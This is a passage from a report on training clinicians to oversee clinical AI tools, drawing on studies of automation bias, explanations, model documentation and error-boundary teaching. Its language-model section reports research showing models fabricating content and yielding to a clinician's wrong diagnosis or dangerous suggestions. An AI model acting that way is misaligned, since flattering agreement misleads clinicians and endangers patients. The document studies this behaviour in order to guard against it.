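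For each possible failure on the list, the analyst can ask whether a well-trained, motivated clinician would still fail. If she would, the remedy has to be a design change, more time or more authority. The table applies this test to the embolism tool.

| Step | What the radiologist must perceive or know | How the step can fail | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Whether the tool analysed the scan | A scan that the tool could not process looks the same as one it did not flag | Design |
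| Notice | When the result arrives | The flag appears after she has signed her report | Design |
| Judge | What share of flags are right at her hospital | She assumes that nearly all flags are right, or that most are false | Training |
| Judge | Which scans the tool handles badly | She trusts the absence of a flag on a blurred scan | Training, or a design that withholds the result |
| Check | What the arteries show where the tool marked nothing | She searches less carefully because there is no flag | Design, with training that includes practice |
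| Check | Whether she has searched every artery | She stops early because forty scans are waiting | Time |
| Override | How to record a finding that contradicts the tool | The software demands a written reason when she disagrees and none when she agrees | Design |
| Override | Whether she may overrule the tool | A junior doctor lets a false flag stand because only a consultant may dismiss it | Authority |
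| Report | What counts as a fault and whom to tell | She dismisses a run of false flags after a scanner change and tells nobody | Training |
| Report | Whether the patient turned out to have a clot | She never hears about a clot that she and the tool both missed | Design |

Training is the only remedy for two of these ten failures and part of the remedy for two more. Another department would draw up a different list, but a hospital that responds to every failure with a training course is probably wasting some of its effort. For the failures that training can address, the second column gives a first outline of what users need to know.

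The most dangerous failure is probably a hasty search of an unflagged scan, because only that search can catch the clots the tool misses. Telling radiologists to be careful is a weak remedy, since the clinicians Levy and colleagues studied believed they were being thorough. Having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the tool's result is more likely to produce a full search. But if this added 30 seconds to each of 1,000 scans, the department would need more than eight extra hours of radiologists' time. Without those hours, the extra step would put radiologists under time pressure, which also causes hasty searches.

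### Oversight tasks in Utah's prescribing pilot

A task analysis for one system may be of little use for another, and the kind of oversight a single system requires can change over time. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, 2026) describes a Utah pilot, begun in October 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This limit is a safer design in the sense of ISO 14971. The system cannot prescribe isotretinoin, an acne capsule that can cause severe birth defects, so no physician has to catch that mistake.

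For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each of the AI's prescriptions. She can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but the main danger is that she starts approving out of habit. If the AI were right 98 times in 100, a physician who approved everything without looking would approve only two wrong prescriptions in 100, and she might never find out about them.

From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after the AI has made them. By the time she finds an error, the patient may already be using the treatment. To override the AI, she has to reach the patient, stop the treatment and arrange another, so she needs to know how to do this and have the time.

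After the 500th patient, she checks only a weekly sample, so most prescriptions go unreviewed. Her main task is now to notice whether the system's error rate is too high, which requires some statistics. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, a sample of 20 prescriptions has a 67% chance of containing no errors. A physician who has learned only to judge individual prescriptions could easily take a week without errors as proof that the system is safe.

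The same caution applies to loosening oversight. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After 500 without an error, the plausible maximum falls to about 0.6%, provided she would have recognised an error.

### Whether on-screen explanations can replace training

Many systems show reasons for their output, such as a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the result) or a paragraph of text. To reduce automation bias, CIEHF recommends that AI applications explain their behaviour and let users query it. If an explanation exposed each error as it happened, clinicians would need to learn less about errors in advance.

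Under ISO 14971, though, an explanation looks more like a warning than a safer design. The Johner Institute classes on-screen guidance and pop-up warnings as information, along with training courses. An explanation helps only if the clinician reads it, understands it and draws the right conclusion.

The best test of whether heatmaps help clinicians spot bad AI advice found little evidence that they do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI advice with or without heatmaps. The clinicians read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was to see two cases without AI, three with advice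 from a reasonably accurate model, and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Advice from | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful benefit is still possible, but clinicians with heatmaps did much worse than clinicians with no AI.

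The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, in areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour says in the article that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. If so, adding heatmaps to a system increases the training its users need, because they have to learn what a highlighted collarbone implies.

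Other studies of images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heatmap was added, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants diagnosed more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone. That comparison combined all the cases, so it does not show whether the explanations helped dermatologists catch the AI's errors.

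### Explanations in words

Language models can give reasons in ordinary medical prose, which a clinician can check more easily than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

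Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong advice only partly support this conclusion. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning. With the plain diagnosis they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. With the list, the figures were 63.3% and 80.0%. Reasoning therefore helped radiologists reject errors much more often than a list did, but no more often than a plain answer. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Among the cases where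 all three formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this analysis left out the cases where it could have mattered most.

A study in the journal *Radiology* suggests that a good explanation can make a wrong AI suggestion more persuasive. According to *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Jiyoung Song and colleagues had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). At that second odds ratio, if readers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions with weaker rationales, they would accept about 42% with better ones.

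In one case, the model mistook a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura (the lining of the lung) for a cancer called synovial sarcoma. The model's rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong answer.

These two studies are compatible because Spitzer and colleagues compared formats, while Song and colleagues compared better rationales with worse ones. A good rationale persuades people to accept right and wrong answers alike, so its overall effect depends heavily on how often the model is right. Users should learn to check a rationale's claims against the image and to give no credit for fluent writing. Reader expertise also lowered the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). A course about AI cannot supply that protection, which comes from years of reading chest images.

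### Showing advice before or after the clinician's own judgement

A hospital or supplier can also choose when the advice appears. Clinicians who see it before forming their own view may stay too close to it (anchoring), but those who see it afterwards may cling to their first impression and reject good advice.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 153 primary care physicians each diagnose 12 skin images with AI advice. The advice was a prediction, either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a language model's explanation. Some physicians made a diagnosis first and revised it after seeing the AI's answer. Others saw the answer from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

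The researchers also counted "deferential" physicians, who gave correct diagnoses only when the AI was correct. Showing the AI's answer first increased the share of deferential physicians most, by 19 percentage points, in the group that received a language model's explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice.

This is thin evidence for a firm rule. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 percentage points is only three or four physicians. The measure is also crude because it counts physicians as deferential if they missed the diagnosis on every image the AI got wrong, even if they ignored the AI. Each physician typically saw two or three such images, and physicians working alone put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still have a 69%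 to 78% chance of being counted as deferential. The study also found that wrong advice barely reduced physicians' accuracy, but this finding is weaker than it looks because their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from studies of diagnostic decision support, in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and hardly at all when they came later. The best order may depend on the task. Early suggestions can help a doctor who might otherwise never think of a rare disease. The radiologist reading for pulmonary embolism already knows what she is looking for, so an early hint helps her less, and it can do more harm if she cuts her search short because the system flagged nothing.

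For the embolism tool, there is a reasonable case for asking radiologists to record their own reading before they see its flag, as long as the department provides the time and checks that they do not then dismiss correct flags. But hiding the flag may not be enough, because if the tool also moves suspicious scans to the top of the reading list, a scan's position reveals the result before the radiologist opens it. Radiologists cannot learn to ignore the order of their list, so the supplier would have to hide the reason for a scan's position, for example by mixing flagged scans with others that are urgent for different reasons.

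## Specifying what each user needs to know

The task analysis of the embolism tool showed where a radiologist needs knowledge, but only roughly what to teach her. Researchers have tried to find out more by asking clinicians what they want to know before using a system.

In the best-known study, *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for each prediction, including, in advance, what the system was good and bad at, what its point of view was, and what its developers had designed it to do. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion, such as her standards and how her habits fit with their own.

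In prostate cancer grading, a model's "point of view" is how strictly it grades. Pathologists often disagree about the grade of a cancer, and a model learns from whichever pathologists labelled its training data, so it may be stricter or more lenient than the person using it. A pathologist who knows that a model tends to grade high can allow for it, as she would with a colleague.

Two years later, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) described how the same group had tried to meet these requests and found that some of the information did not exist. The pathologists wanted to know how the system handled tissue that they themselves find difficult, such as crushed samples. The training data recorded only the cancer grade, so the engineers could not answer until experts had added more labels. Knowledge of the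 model's odd mistakes was scattered among several engineers. A supplier may not have the answers when a hospital asks the same questions.

Later work has added to the list without making it much more precise. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands, who wanted details about the patients in the training data, accuracy figures that relate to treatment decisions, and specific warnings. Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, reviewed 58 articles and found that most descriptions of what physicians need were minimal and ambiguous. Another review, *AI in the Health Sector*, names five areas of competence (AI fundamentals, ethics and law, data analysis, communication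 and teamwork, and the evaluation of AI tools), but a radiologist could study all five without learning which scans to search twice.

Basing training on interviews also has a limit, because clinicians may ask for things that do not help them catch errors. One pathologist told Cai and colleagues that he or she might have ignored the model more often if he or she had not known how well it agreed with subspecialists. That knowledge increases trust in every prediction, including the wrong ones. Mingels also notes that many of the clinicians seemed to lack a deep understanding of AI, which may have kept them from saying what they needed.

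### A specification for one system

The table lists these requests as eight items, filled in with invented details for the embolism tool. Each item is included because a radiologist would oversee the tool less well without it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require suppliers to provide much of this information, but the hospital has to work out the local figures and write the last two entries itself.

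| Item | Entry for the embolism tool | Why oversight needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and excluded patients | Adults scanned for a suspected clot; not children | Nobody has tested the tool's accuracy outside these limits |
| Data the system receives | The CT images, without history, blood tests or earlier scans | The radiologist has to take account of everything else |
| Accuracy, overall and by patient group | Finds 90% of clots overall but 50% after lung surgery | The overall figure hides the patients who need the most careful search |
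| Known error patterns | Often misses clots on scans blurred by breathing | She can look harder where a miss is likely |
| Meaning of the score and threshold | 82% of flags are right among patients with a suspected clot | She can judge how much weight a flag deserves |
| Signs of malfunction | Normally flags about 22% of these scans | She can tell a broken tool from a run of healthy patients |
| What to do on disagreement | Report any clot she sees; look again before dismissing a flag | Otherwise the result may depend on rank or confidence |
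| How to report a fault | A named person, a phone number and a list of details to record | Overriding an error protects one patient, and reporting it can protect others |

### Intended use and the INFLUENCE tool

A Dutch online tool called INFLUENCE shows how a system can mislead people who do not know its purpose. It estimates the risk that breast cancer will come back in or near the treated breast, or appear in the other one, within five years of surgery. Van Maaren, Hueting and colleagues (2024), in *The INFLUENCE 3.0 model*, explain that it is meant to support decisions about follow-up visits after surgery. Mingels cites a published review of breast cancer tools that presented INFLUENCE as a guide to primary therapy, the patient's first treatment, and says this use led to inadequate treatment recommendations. Mingels does not describe any patient being harmed.

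The mistake is easy to make because the tool takes a patient's treatments as inputs. A doctor could enter the same woman twice, once with chemotherapy and once without, and read the difference in risk as the benefit of chemotherapy. But the model was trained on a cancer registry, and doctors had chosen which of those patients should have chemotherapy, presumably those at higher risk. If the women given chemotherapy started with twice the risk of the others and the drug halved it, both groups would relapse equally often and the drug would seem useless. The model adjusts for tumour size, grade and several other factors, but it cannot adjust for everything the doctors considered.

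Its users also need to know which patients the developers left out. Van Maaren and colleagues excluded men, patients with a second breast tumour diagnosed within 90 days of the first, and patients whose surgeons had not removed the whole tumour. The previous version was unsuitable for women who had drug treatment before surgery, but the current version has separate models for them. A training sheet therefore has to name the version it describes.

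The way clinicians use a system can also change after a hospital has introduced it properly. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, warn of "scope creep", in which clinicians start to make diagnoses with a device that regulators approved only for screening or triage. If the supplier sells the embolism tool only to move urgent scans up the reading list, an emergency doctor who sends a patient home because the tool raised no flag is using it as a diagnostic test.

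Some clinicians will want to use a system outside its stated limits. One doctor whom Mingels interviewed objected to fixed age limits because some patients of 72 are fitter than others in their sixties. Giving the reason for each exclusion therefore helps. Clinicians have some room for judgement when the reason is "not tested over 70", but very little when it is "misses half of clots after lung surgery".

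### Inputs, accuracy and error patterns

Asking an engineer what data a model uses may not produce a helpful answer. When Cai and colleagues tried it, one engineer replied "images and metadata". They learned more by asking, "What inputs does it not take in that a doctor would normally consider?" The engineer then explained, for example, that the model had not learned from how a disease progresses over time. Similarly, Habli and colleagues note that software for detecting deteriorating patients has only the electronic record, while a nurse can see from the end of the bed that someone looks ill.

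Accuracy figures need the same kind of translation. Suppose that 20 of the 200 clots at the first hospital are in patients who have had lung surgery, and that the embolism tool finds 10 of those 20 clots and 170 of the other 180 (94%). Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, yet half the clots it misses are in a small group that a radiologist could easily recognise. Habli and colleagues make the general point that overall figures can hide such cases, particularly in patients with several illnesses and in groups with little training data.

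Developers often report the area under the curve, or AUC. For a model that predicts recurrence, this is the chance that it predicts a higher risk for a patient whose cancer returns than for one whose cancer does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The clinicians in the Dutch interviews found the AUC hard to use. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for the decision at hand.

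Another clinician wanted to know how many patients the developers had trained the model on, as a sign of how good it was, but this is a weak sign. Van Maaren and colleagues had data on 49,631 women who had no drug treatment before surgery, but their model's AUC for cancer in the other breast was only 0.68, which is poor by their own scale. A hospital should put the training patients' characteristics on the sheet, since they help a clinician judge whether her patient resembles them, and can put the number of patients in an appendix.

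Users also need to know about errors that no human would make. For example, the prostate model sometimes divided a single gland in two and marked one half as cancer. A user who sees this without warning may lose confidence in a system that is usually right. Cai and colleagues therefore told pathologists about such errors beforehand and gave examples, and a few of the pathologists later said that the warning had helped.

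### What a flag means

Among patients with a suspected clot, 20% of whom have one, 82% of the embolism tool's flags are right. Suppose the hospital then runs the tool on chest scans done for other reasons, such as cancer check-ups, and only 2% of these show a clot. In 1,000 such scans, 20 show a clot, and the tool flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which makes 49 false flags. So 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, are right.

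The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Few radiologists will work this out while reading scans, but they can use odds as a shortcut. A flag multiplies the odds of a clot by the sensitivity divided by the false-flag rate, which here is 90% ÷ 5% = 18. For a patient with a suspected clot, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, or a probability of 82%. For a patient having a cancer check-up, it raises them from 1:49 to 18:49, or 27%. Both calculations assume that the tool is equally accurate in the two groups. It may not be, for example if unsuspected clots tend to be smaller.

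The absence of a flag, however, is more reliable in the second group, where about one in 467 unflagged scans shows a clot, compared with one in 39 in the first. A radiologist who reads both kinds of scan should therefore take flags more seriously in the first group and worry less about unflagged scans in the second. She would not learn to do either from a single accuracy figure on a training slide.

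If the tool also displays a score, users need to know whether it is a probability. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a clot only if someone has checked that about 80% of similar patients with that score had one. Otherwise, it may show only that the scan looks more suspicious than one scored 0.6. Users should also know the threshold for flagging a scan. The tool flags neither a scan just below the threshold nor one far below it, but the radiologist might want to look at the first one again.

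### Malfunction, disagreement and faults

Users can recognise a malfunction only if they know how the tool normally behaves. It should flag about 22% of scans ordered for a suspected clot. If a radiologist reads 40 of these in a session and sees no flag, the tool has probably stopped working, because chance alone would produce such a session about once in 20,000. The tool flags only about 7% of cancer check-up scans, so a session of 40 without a flag would happen by chance about once in 16 and is weak evidence of a malfunction.

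Disagreement between a physician and an algorithm is harder to plan for. Schuitmaker and colleagues note that two experienced physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning to each other and find the mistake. A physician cannot get this kind of explanation from an algorithm, and it is often unclear how much weight to give the algorithm's answer. Some articles in their review therefore recommend training physicians to handle such disagreements, but the review found little concrete guidance on how to do so.

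Cai and colleagues offer the best worked example. They found that their model was better than general pathologists at telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. In a trial of the system, they advised 20 pathologists to consider the model's answer carefully if they were unsure between the two grades and the model had chosen group 1, to avoid grading too high. This advice starts from the pathologist's own first impression and covers a single situation, so it is clear when to apply it. Pathologists later described it as the most useful part of the onboarding.

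Of the 17 pathologists who gave feedback, nine mentioned the advice. With the model's help, these nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without the model, the two groups scored 71% and 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the researchers made the comparison after seeing the data. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because pathologists who had seen the advice work may have been more likely to remember it.

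The hospital could write two rules for the embolism tool. If the radiologist sees a clot that the tool did not flag, she reports it, because the tool misses one clot in ten. If the tool marks an artery that looks clear to her, she examines it again. If she is still unsure and the patient was scanned for a suspected clot, she asks a colleague. In a routine cancer check-up, where most flags are false, her second look will more often be enough.

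A radiologist needs to know that a useful fault report includes the scan, the time, the software version, what the tool displayed and what she found. She also needs to know that a report is worth making even when she caught the error and the patient came to no harm.

### Language-model tools

Scribes and chat assistants need all eight items, but they also behave in ways that image readers do not. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a change in the clinician's role from making decisions to reviewing what AI has produced. Four behaviours make this review difficult:

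- Fabrication. The model may state something false as fluently as something true, such as a symptom the patient never mentioned or a reference that does not exist. Users need to know which statements to check against the record or the original source.
- Omission. A draft can leave out an important fact without any visible gap. In the labelling experiment by Levy and colleagues, clinicians who had been better at the task beforehand were no less likely to trust the software too much or to add too little of their own. AHRQ adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a doctor who relies on a scribe may recall less about the patient. It is probably safer to check the draft straight after the visit than at the end of the day.
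- Variation. The same question can produce different answers on different occasions. A user who asks once sees only one of them and should not assume that the model would repeat it.
- Yielding to the user. If a doctor mentions her own diagnosis in the question, the model may adopt it and present it as an independent opinion.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues measured the last two in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (March 2026). They gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, some of which let a model reason for longer. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis anyway.

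When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Lopez and colleagues point out that some of this gain came from copying. When the list left it out, the models included the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 points less often than when they worked alone. This drop varied widely by model, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o to zero for one version of Gemini 3 Pro.

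The misleading lists also contained next steps that could harm the patient. The researchers ran each case 20 times. Of the steps that expert reviewers thought could lead to death, the models on average repeated 32% in at least one run but only 5% in more than half of the runs. A doctor who asks once might receive a dangerous suggestion that most other runs would not produce.

In another experiment, a simulated clinician argued against the models' diagnoses. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A doctor who persuaded GPT-4o to agree with her would have learned almost nothing about whether she was right. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction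 only 26% to 28% of the time.

No clinicians took part in these simulated conversations, and suppliers have since released newer models, so the figures may not apply to a current product. The differences between models matter more for training than the figures do. A hospital has to find out whether its own assistant tends to give in or resist, and tell users what it found.

For models that are easily swayed by the user's opinion, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's diagnoses before telling it one's own. Xu and colleagues advise clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer. A doctor can do both by writing her diagnosis down and leaving it out of the question. If she has to include it, she can say that she is unsure. In the three models tested, this recovered most or all of the lost accuracy, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most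 dangerous suggestions.

AHRQ also warns that people check information less carefully when it confirms what they already believe. A model that repeats the doctor's own idea produces this kind of information.

### What different roles need

A radiologist needs only part of the knowledge that a hospital's staff collectively have about an AI tool. Health Education England, which planned training for NHS staff until 2023, divided the workforce into five groups, or archetypes. Shapers set national policy and regulation. Drivers lead local adoption and decide what to buy. Creators develop AI systems, Embedders install, test and monitor them, and Users work with them. One person can belong to several groups, and a team can divide the advanced knowledge among its members.

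Clinical safety officers are among the Embedders. Supervising clinicians have no archetype of their own but are usually Users with additional duties. The table draws on Health Education England's lists for the other three roles, and the supervisor's row extends those lists.

| Role | Archetype | What this person needs to know | Example for the embolism tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | The eight items, and how to explain the AI's part in a decision to a patient | Which unflagged scans to search most carefully |
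| Supervisor | None of its own | The eight items, and how junior staff tend to misuse the tool | Whether trainees dismiss flags without looking again |
| Buyer | Driver | Evidence of accuracy, fit with local patients, liability, and the cost of updates | Whether the supplier tested it on patients after lung surgery |
| Safety officer | Embedder | How the system fails, how to test it locally, how staff report incidents, and what to do when it stops working | How scans reach a reader if the tool goes down |

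The buyer's questions affect what everyone else can learn. If she does not ask for accuracy by patient group before signing the contract, the supplier may never produce the figures, and whoever writes the radiologists' training will not have them to include. Health Education England makes Embedders responsible for designing product-specific training, so they should see the buyer's questions before the purchase.

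Its list for Users also includes evidence standards and the governance of research and clinical trials. These topics suit a consultant who advises on purchases, but a nurse answering sepsis alerts has little use for them. Health Education England accepts that needs vary with the person's responsibilities and the risk of the technology. A hospital with limited teaching time should cover the eight items first.

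### Model cards and "model facts" labels

Two standard formats could supply part of this content. A model card, which the FDA's draft guidance suggests, is a one- or two-page summary of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. Google introduced it mainly to help developers communicate with each other. The "model facts" label, a later adaptation for clinicians, borrows from the boxes that summarise a drug's benefits and risks. It is meant to show clinicians how and when to use a model's output, and when not to.

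Mingels showed participants both formats, filled in for the same model, along with a third example based on TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for research papers on prediction models. They liked the model card least and the first page of the model facts label most. They still wanted information that the label lacked, including how many patients the model was trained on, which patients the developers had excluded, and how common each outcome was in the data. The TRIPOD-AI example contained these details, but some clinicians thought they might as well read the paper. Everyone saw the examples in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

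Users can also like a label without understanding it. Mingels cites a 2025 study in which healthcare staff did not understand the table of performance and validation results in a model facts label. The AI experts in the interviews said developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely, partly because they lack the clinical background to know which limitations matter.

Even a well-completed label leaves gaps, because the developer writes one document for every customer. It cannot include the share of flags that are right at a particular hospital or the name of the person who takes fault reports. Clinicians also cannot learn from a table of accuracy figures what to do when they disagree with the model. Cai and colleagues found that even detailed descriptions and graphs of performance gave pathologists no strategy for using the model, and suggested that model cards should turn their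 figures into explicit advice. The label is best used as a source for a local guide. A hospital can take the intended use, exclusions and test results from it, add its own figures and rules, and put the result on one page that users can open from inside the software.

### Whether users need to know how the model works

The articles that Schuitmaker and colleagues reviewed disagree about whether physicians need to understand how AI works. Some recommend teaching medical students core computer science and the technology behind AI. Others argue that physicians need not understand a model's inner workings as long as someone can validate its results. They compare such models to aspirin, which doctors prescribed successfully long before anyone knew how it worked.

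The comparison is useful but incomplete, because doctors who did not know how aspirin worked still knew its dose, its side effects and which patients should avoid it. The eight items give similar knowledge about an AI system, and a clinician can learn them without studying neural networks.

The best argument for teaching more is that no list of known errors is complete. A clinician who understands how a system works may be able to foresee a failure the supplier never found. Knowing how a system works helped drivers using adaptive cruise control but not the letter writers whom Rismani and colleagues studied. Neither group were clinicians, so whether it helps clinicians is still an open question.

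A reasonable rule is to teach users a fact about how the model works only if it helps them predict or recognise an error. Cai and colleagues told pathologists that their model had learned to match visual patterns to diseases but had not learned biology, which explains why it could split a gland in two. Another useful fact is the difference between language models and systems built for a single classification task, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* treats as part of basic AI literacy. A user who knows that a language model's output involves chance will be less surprised when its answer changes, and may think to ask twice. Most lessons on how training algorithms work don't help users predict or recognise errors. The hospital still needs people who understand those algorithms, but they can be the Embedders who test the system rather than every clinician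 who uses it.

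## Teaching users where the system fails

According to its specification, the embolism tool often misses clots on scans blurred by breathing. A radiologist who has read this still has to remember it when a blurred scan comes up late in a long session. Researchers have tried to make such knowledge easier to use by teaching people with examples of a system's successes and failures. The results are mixed, and most participants were members of the public doing simple tasks.

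### What an overall accuracy figure leaves out

The embolism tool is right on 94% of scans, but that figure is an average, so a radiologist can't use it to decide which answers to override. At most, she can compare it with her own accuracy and decide whether to accept every answer or ignore the tool.

A model's stated accuracy affects how much people trust it. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) showed this in large randomised experiments with laypeople, although the effect faded quickly once people had seen how the model performed.

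A model's accuracy on similar cases is more useful to users than its overall accuracy. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) asked 272 people to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the model's answers. Others also saw either its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or how often it had been right about similar people. Any of this extra information improved people's results, but it was the confidence scores and the figures for similar people that helped them tell when to trust an answer. The figures for similar people helped slightly more. Such figures can also mislead. Half of the model's wrong answers in the study came with a reassuring number, because the researchers had chosen the cases that way.

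### How people work out an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn a system's error boundary without any teaching. In their online game, players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer, and the player could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so it paid to accept only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made the defects impossible to predict from the objects' appearance, so players could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

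On average, players improved with practice, but learning could be uneven. Marvin was wrong about small circles of any colour. After one player lost money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on those but kept accepting its answers about small blue ones. She eventually learned to override it on blue ones too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour was irrelevant. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

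Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when Marvin failed on a single combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They earned less as the number of visible features grew, because each mistake had more possible explanations.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In some versions, Marvin gave wrong answers for 70%, 85% or all of the objects that fitted a description, and for none of the others. The share of players making the best choice rose with practice in all of these versions. In another version, Marvin was wrong for 85% of the objects that fitted the description and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting its answer earns an average of only 1 cent, so players had little reason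 to learn when to trust it.

The embolism tool is more like this last version. It misses half of the clots in patients who have had lung surgery, but also about 6% of those in everyone else. The players also found out after every round whether they had been right, while radiologists often do not.

Experience teaches people something about real systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that could consult several AI systems became better at picking the right answer when the systems disagreed, even though the teams received no information about the systems' past performance. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they had learned where their tool tends to go wrong and rechecked those findings more carefully. Nobody checked whether the patterns they had noticed were real. Even if the patterns were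 real, patients were exposed to the tool's errors while the radiologists learned.

### Choosing the cases to teach

Clinicians could learn the same patterns from selected cases before using the system on patients. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) describes a method for choosing those cases.

One account describes the user as following two rules. She uses one to reach her own answer to a case, and the other, the reliance rule, to decide whether to give that answer or the AI's. Teaching should change only the reliance rule, because she already knows her job.

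Under the reliance rule, the user compares each new case with the teaching cases. If it closely resembles one, she does what she learned to do there. If it resembles several with conflicting lessons, she gives more weight to the closer ones. If it resembles none, she falls back on her habits from before the training. Each teaching case therefore has a radius, which is how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply.

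To choose the cases, the method needs a collection of old ones with known answers. For each, it compares how likely the user and the AI are to be wrong, and marks whether she should rely on the AI. It then scores any possible teaching set *D* by the mistakes that she would still make after learning from it:

*L*(*D*) = Σᵢ ℓ( *M*(*zᵢ*, *aᵢ*; *D*), *yᵢ* )

Here *zᵢ* is what the user sees in case *i*, *aᵢ* is what the AI shows her, and *yᵢ* is the correct answer. *M* is the final answer she would give after being taught with *D*, and ℓ is the penalty if that answer is wrong. *L*(*D*) is the total penalty for her remaining mistakes.

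The method starts with an empty set and adds one case at a time. At each step it picks the case *z* and the radius γ that make the new total as small as possible:

choose (*z*, γ) to minimise *L*( *D* ∪ {(*z*, γ)} )

The one condition is that at least a share α of the old cases within the radius must call for the same choice as *z*, so that the lesson is true of most cases it covers. If α is 100% and people learn as the model assumes, this procedure achieves at least 63% of the improvement from the best possible set of the same size.

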